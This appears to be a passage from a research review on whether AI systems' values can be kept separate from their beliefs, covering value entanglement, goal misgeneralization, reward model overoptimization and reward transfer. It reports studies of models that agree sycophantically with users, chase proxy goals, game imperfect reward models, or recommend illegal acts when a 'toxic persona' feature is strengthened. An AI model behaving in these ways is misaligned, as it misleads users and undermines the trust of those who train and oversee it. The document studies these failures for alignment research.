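Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, applied this to moral, grammatical and economic value. Their study therefore concerns confusion between kinds of value, not between value and belief. They wrote sentences in which the morality of an action was unrelated to the number of grammatical errors or the price of an object in the background. Correlations between the ratings should then be close to zero:

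| Rater | Grammar and morality | Price and morality |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.05 | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Qwen rated the grammar of sentences on a scale from −10 to 10. It gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 and one about paying for clean water 9.29. Moral content affected the grammar ratings, but bad grammar didn't make an action seem less moral. Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini kept grammar and morality about as separate as people did.

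Suppressing or reversing the moral direction in Qwen improved its grammar ratings and raised the correlation between its price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. This was only a partial repair, because the correlation was 0.78 when the model rated the objects by themselves. Removing the direction also made the model worse at moral judgement, so developers couldn't leave it out permanently.

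A watch's price is a matter of fact, though Cho and colleagues treat price as a kind of value. Their price result is therefore close to a case of moral feeling distorting a belief, and it suggests that such distortion can sometimes be reversed.

Other work has studied truth and preference separately. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported directions that distinguish true statements from false ones, and Mantas Mazeika and colleagues showed that simple probes can read a model's preferences from its internal activity. These findings do not establish that the two are independent. To test that, researchers would need to change what a single model treats as true and check that its preferences over finished outcomes stay the same, then do the reverse.

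Wang and colleagues found that strengthening a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. So a model's conduct can get worse without its accuracy falling, at least when this one feature is strengthened. But the original training on wrong advice activated several such features together, which may be why its effects are hard to separate.

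### Conduct that looks like bad values

A system can also behave badly because its beliefs about the world are wrong, even when its values are sound. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows how such behaviour can persist. It considers a system that wants only approval and can either agree with a mistaken user or correct the mistake. In reality, agreeing wins approval with probability p_S, and correcting wins it with probability p_H. But the system's world model has only one parameter, θ. It assumes that agreeing succeeds with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ, treating honesty and agreeableness as opposites.

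If the system agrees a share s of the time, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ = s × p_S + (1 − s) × (1 − p_H)

and it goes on to agree whenever θ is above 0.5. Suppose p_S is 0.6 and p_H is 0.8, so correction is the better policy. A system that always agrees finds that θ is 0.6 and concludes that correction would succeed only 40% of the time. It never tries correction, so it never learns otherwise. A system that always corrects arrives at a θ of 0.2 and carries on correcting. The tipping point is at 75% agreement.

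| p_S | p_H | Result with the one-number model | Result with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Keeps whichever habit it has | Corrects |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Alternates | Corrects |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Keeps whichever habit it has | Agrees |

Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on a system's built-in assumptions than on the size of its rewards, and report that six families of language models behaved as the theory predicts. The last row of the table limits that conclusion, because accurate beliefs make that system sycophantic when approval was the wrong goal to give it. The one-number model is also very restrictive. Ordinary RLHF samples varied answers and reinforces the ones that score well, so the system has more chances to learn that corrections succeed.

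Still, an observer who saw the stuck system keep agreeing with users, even though this lowered its approval rate, would naturally conclude that it liked agreeing and might try to fix its values by rewarding honesty more. Raising p_H from 0.8 to 0.95 would have no effect on a system that never corrects anyone, but making it try a few hundred corrections could change its behavior.

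## What happens to the separation in unfamiliar situations

The stuck system never tried correcting users, so its experience couldn't reveal the fault in its world model. Training data can similarly fail to determine a system's goal, even when the people who supplied the data made no mistakes. The problem appears only after a distribution shift, when the system meets situations that differ from those in its training.

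### A goal and its usual sign

Suppose a developer trains a system on records from a clinic where every patient has the same bacterial infection. Patients who take an antibiotic recover within a week and the others don't. The raters, who know this, value recovery at 10 and side effects at −2, so they score the antibiotic 8 points above rest. Two reward functions fit these scores perfectly. Both subtract 2 for side effects, but one gives 10 for recovery and the other gives 10 for taking the antibiotic. The developer can't distinguish them by collecting more records from this clinic, because recovery and the antibiotic always occur together.

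The system then moves to a clinic for colds, where the chance of recovery is 0.5 with or without the drug:

| Reward function | Infection clinic: antibiotic and rest | Cold clinic: antibiotic and rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for recovery | 8 and 0 | 3 and 5 |
| 10 for taking the antibiotic | 8 and 0 | 8 and 0 |

A trained network might also split the 10 points. If it gives a share w to recovery and the remainder to the antibiotic, the antibiotic scores 10(1 − w) − 2 points more than rest in the cold clinic. The system therefore recommends rest only if w is above 0.8, so it could have learned mostly the right goal and still give the wrong advice.

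No one in this example has a false belief. The system may even know that antibiotics do nothing for colds and recommend them anyway because it values them. A few records of patients with colds would resolve the problem, but the developer has to think of including them.

### When the goal is certain but the beliefs are not

In the reverse case, the observer knows the medical AI's goal but not its beliefs, and can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the results of every available decision match the true probabilities there.

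Their medical AI is grounded in this sense. It chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients of five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Types 1 and 4 have blood pressure at level 1, and the other types have it at level 0. Treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. Now suppose a second drug holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Here are two world models that fit everything the AI has seen:

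| Patient type | Usual level | Works at level 1, first model | Works at level 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both |
| 2 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 5 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| Success rates of treatments 0 and 1 | | 20% and 80% | 80% and 40% |

The two models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is normally at level 1, but different predictions for the other three types, which nobody has ever seen at that level. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and one with the second would choose treatment 0.

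Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can rule out a decision. If the change fixes some variable at z, and the agent knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment d\* exactly when some other treatment d satisfies

P_d(success and z) > P_d\*(success and z) + 1 − P_d\*(z)

The left side is the worst case for d, in which it fails for everyone who isn't normally at z. The right side is the best case for d\*, in which it works for all of those people. The observer could rule out treatment 0 only if 0.4 were more than 0.2 + 0.6, and treatment 1 only if 0.2 were more than 0.4 + 0.6, so the observer can rule out neither. If level 1 were more common, the observer could learn more about the new situation from the past. For example, if treatment 1 still worked for everyone at level 1 and treatment 0 for half of them, the observer could rule out treatment 0 once more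 than two thirds of patients were normally at that level.

If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out anything it might do. Observing it in several environments narrows the possibilities, while uncertainty about its goal widens them. In the example, treatment 1's success rate in the AI's world model could be as much as 0.4 lower than treatment 0's. If the AI has instead learned its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of successes, Bellot and colleagues can guarantee only that treatment 1's rate is less than 0.64 lower.

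These are worst cases, and a doctor would find many of the possible world models far-fetched. In the second model, for instance, treatment 0 works for type 5 patients only after the other drug changes their blood pressure. Assumptions about what causes what can exclude such models. Without those assumptions, an auditor has to find out the agent's beliefs as well as its values.

### Skills that carried over and goals that did not

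Early experiments showed that trained agents can learn to pursue a sign of the goal instead of the goal itself. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. An agent that keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal shows *goal misgeneralization*. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

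In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, although they needed only half of them. Keys, like the antibiotic, were useful only as a means to something else, but the agents pursued them for their own sake.

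The CoinRun agents also had separate parts: an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to places next to the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference. When the researchers let agents pass through the wall, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times, away from the spot the critic rated highest. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. So even if a design has a separate component for values and its designers specify the reward correctly, that component may not learn the right goal.

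In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) described an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was collecting. They also gave a language model ten example sums, each with two unknown letters whose values it had to ask for. When it was then given 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of the paper's examples to produce the effect, so these are little evidence of how often it happens.

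Being able to improve a system's beliefs without changing its values is an advantage only if the values are right. If they are wrong, better beliefs can make this kind of failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a system with a biased reward model and an improved world model plans more competently towards the wrong goal. In the cold clinic, a system that values antibiotics for their own sake would get better at persuading patients to take them.

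### Optimisation that creates its own unfamiliar situations

A system can leave its training data behind without any change in the outside world, because optimisation favours answers unlike those the raters saw. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of people, trained a second reward model to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitation. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

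R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before. The constants α and β depend on things such as the size of the imitation reward model and the amount of data behind it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is back to zero at d = e^(α/β). So whatever the constants are, the whole benefit has gone by the time d is about 2.7 times its best value.

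Larger language models did better overall, but the gap between their imitation and gold scores was about the same. Penalising a model for moving away from its starting point didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on preference data, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold score. Theorists are still working out how much optimisation is safe. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the turning point as dependent on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and examines how far developers should let a model move for a given number of comparisons.

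### Reward models on rewritten and unfamiliar text

Small changes in wording can also take a reward model outside what it has learned. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote the questions and answers of a standard benchmark in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. They tested ten leading reward models, and models of every type and size lost accuracy. Among the seven that output a number, the model with the best original score lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

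One change recreates the clinic case almost exactly. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct solution had its final answer in a box, and every wrong one had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, which shows that its high score had depended partly on the formatting.

They also trained reward models of their own. One had the usual training, and the other had an extra penalty for giving different scores to an answer and its paraphrase:

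| Type of question | Usual training, before and after rewriting | With the penalty, before and after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% and 78.3% | 90.5% and 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% and 54.1% | 66.4% and 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% and 75.3% | 78.9% and 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% and 65.9% | 84.9% and 69.1% |

The penalty also helped with changes other than paraphrases, though it lowered accuracy on the original questions and on rewritten safety questions. The averages probably overstate the danger in everyday use, because some of the rewrites are adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code, and others put the question into a cipher. Paraphrasing alone lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same benchmark to compare other training methods meant to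 stop reward models from relying on superficial cues.

A smaller study hints that reward models predict what people like less reliably in new settings, and that their knowledge of facts holds up better. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three annotators to estimate how ten people would divide between two answers, and compared the estimates with an older reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.73 on the four datasets the model had trained on and 0.38 on two new ones. It fell from 0.84 to 0.69 for questions with one correct answer, and from 0.69 to 0.25 for questions with several acceptable answers. This pattern may not hold generally, because the test had only 150 examples, and just ten of them were new questions with a single right answer.

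### Rewards that survive new dynamics

Despite these failures, the separation sometimes holds in unfamiliar situations. Most of the good examples involve new *dynamics*, where the same actions have different effects. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had a program infer a reward function from demonstrations by a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards. They then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy copied from the demonstrations scored −58.8 on the damaged ant. A new policy trained on the inferred reward scored 130.3, because it learned to turn round and crawl with the remaining legs. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The comparison isn't quite even, because the copied policy hadn't practised with the damaged body, but that kind of practice needs a reward function to train on.

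The method works only because it keeps expectations out of the reward. Adding a term to the reward of every step, to give

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the best policy unchanged for any function Φ of the state, where s′ is the next state. Demonstrations therefore can't reveal whether such a term is present. If the learned reward may depend on actions, it tends to become the advantage of each action, which already includes where that action used to lead. In a maze where the demonstrator had gone left around a wall, rewards of this kind kept sending the agent left after the researchers had blocked that route. Fu and colleagues instead learn a reward that depends only on the state, along with a separate function that absorbs Φ, much as Marklund and Van Roy's learner separates r from V. They prove that the reward then transfers to any dynamics, under a mild condition on how the states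 connect, if the true reward also depends only on the state. That condition would misdescribe the rater who likes taking medicine, unless the state records who has taken it.

Learning a reward function isn't always better than copying behaviour. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave several methods 100 demonstrations in small simulated worlds and tested them in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the loss in the worst new world, multiplied by 100, for two training sets of ten worlds each:

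| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned across many worlds, with the learner choosing which | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| One policy that imitates experts across many worlds | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Policy copied from one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned from one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |

A reward learned in one world did worse than a copied policy. In the first column, the variety of worlds mattered more than whether the system learned a reward or copied experts, since a policy that imitated experts in many worlds came close to the best result. In the second column, learning a reward across many worlds was clearly better than anything else.

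The theory fits these results. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward learned under one set of dynamics may lead to the wrong optimal policy under another. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which demonstrations from two sufficiently different worlds allow transfer to any dynamics, while demonstrations from one world allow transfer only to slightly different dynamics. Villin and colleagues show that more demonstrations reduce only part of the loss in a new world. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that matter there but made no difference to behaviour in any of the training worlds. Sometimes the most informative world is one where the expert can't succeed. In mazes with every goal walled off, the expert wandered evenly, which showed that it didn't prefer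 any of the other squares.

The two clinics work in the same way. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for the infection and rest for colds shows that w is above 0.8. But this inference assumes that the doctor knows how both illnesses work, and the sensitivity theorems showed that even small errors in such an assumption can mislead a learner.

### A stated reward as evidence

Designers can also have a system doubt its reward function in situations they never considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, and only in the setting the designer had in mind. They assume that

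P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × G)

where G is the true reward that a system following the stated one would earn in the training setting, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Two candidate rewards that lead to the same behaviour there are about equally likely to be the true one, whichever the designer actually wrote.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests a robot whose designer expects grass and dirt but forgets about lava. The training map has no lava, so any reward or penalty for lava would have worked equally well there. A robot that takes the stated reward literally may drive straight through lava. The inverse-reward-design robot considers many possible values for lava, plans for the worst of them, and goes round it. Both robots did less well when the designer based the reward on a classifier that recognised only grass, dirt and the target. The literal robot was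 then more likely to mistake lava for the target. The other robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a reward that was based on raw sensor readings but matched behaviour planned using the classifier's labels.

Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, and it doesn't always give the right answer. In the cold clinic, the antibiotic is worth 3 or 8, depending on which reward function is correct, and rest is worth 5 or 0. A cautious system would still prescribe the antibiotic, because its worst case is 3, compared with 0 for rest. But the system would know that the two reward functions favor different treatments, which is a reason to ask the designer before prescribing anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be an important use of the method.

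### Which changes each design can survive

Whether a design keeps its values intact depends on what changes. New facts concern things the system already represents, as when it learns that antibiotics don't cure colds, while a new ontology changes the terms themselves. New dynamics fall in between, since the terms stay the same but actions have different effects. Nobody has tested every design against all three, so the entries below are mostly inferences from how the designs work and from the results above:

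| Design | New facts | New dynamics | New ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Needs retraining | Fails if the labels came from one kind of situation | Fails without new labels |
| Assistance game | Survives if its model of people is right | Survives if the person also understands the change | Survives only if θ still has a meaning |
| LeCun's architecture | Survives | Survives once the world model and critic have relearned | Depends on what the intrinsic cost measures |
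| Guaranteed Safe AI | Survives, with a new proof | Fails until someone corrects the world model | Needs a translated specification |
| Scientist AI | Survives | Survives, given data on the change | Needs new definitions of harm from people |
| Active inference with fixed preferences | Survives | Survives, given data on the change | Survives, but only as a preference about observations |
| Written constitution | Survives if a user supplies the facts, less surely if developers train them in | Depends on how varied the training was | The text survives, but its application may not |

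Reward models do worst because their scores already include expectations about what answers lead to. When those expectations go out of date, a language model that has learned the new facts still gets the old scores. Designs with a fixed value component cope better with new dynamics because, as with the ant's reward, the system can work out a new way to reach the same goal. That helps only if the component contains the goal itself. A designer who had seen only the infection clinic might write "patients take their antibiotics" into a cost module or a specification, and the system would then pursue that in the cold clinic too.
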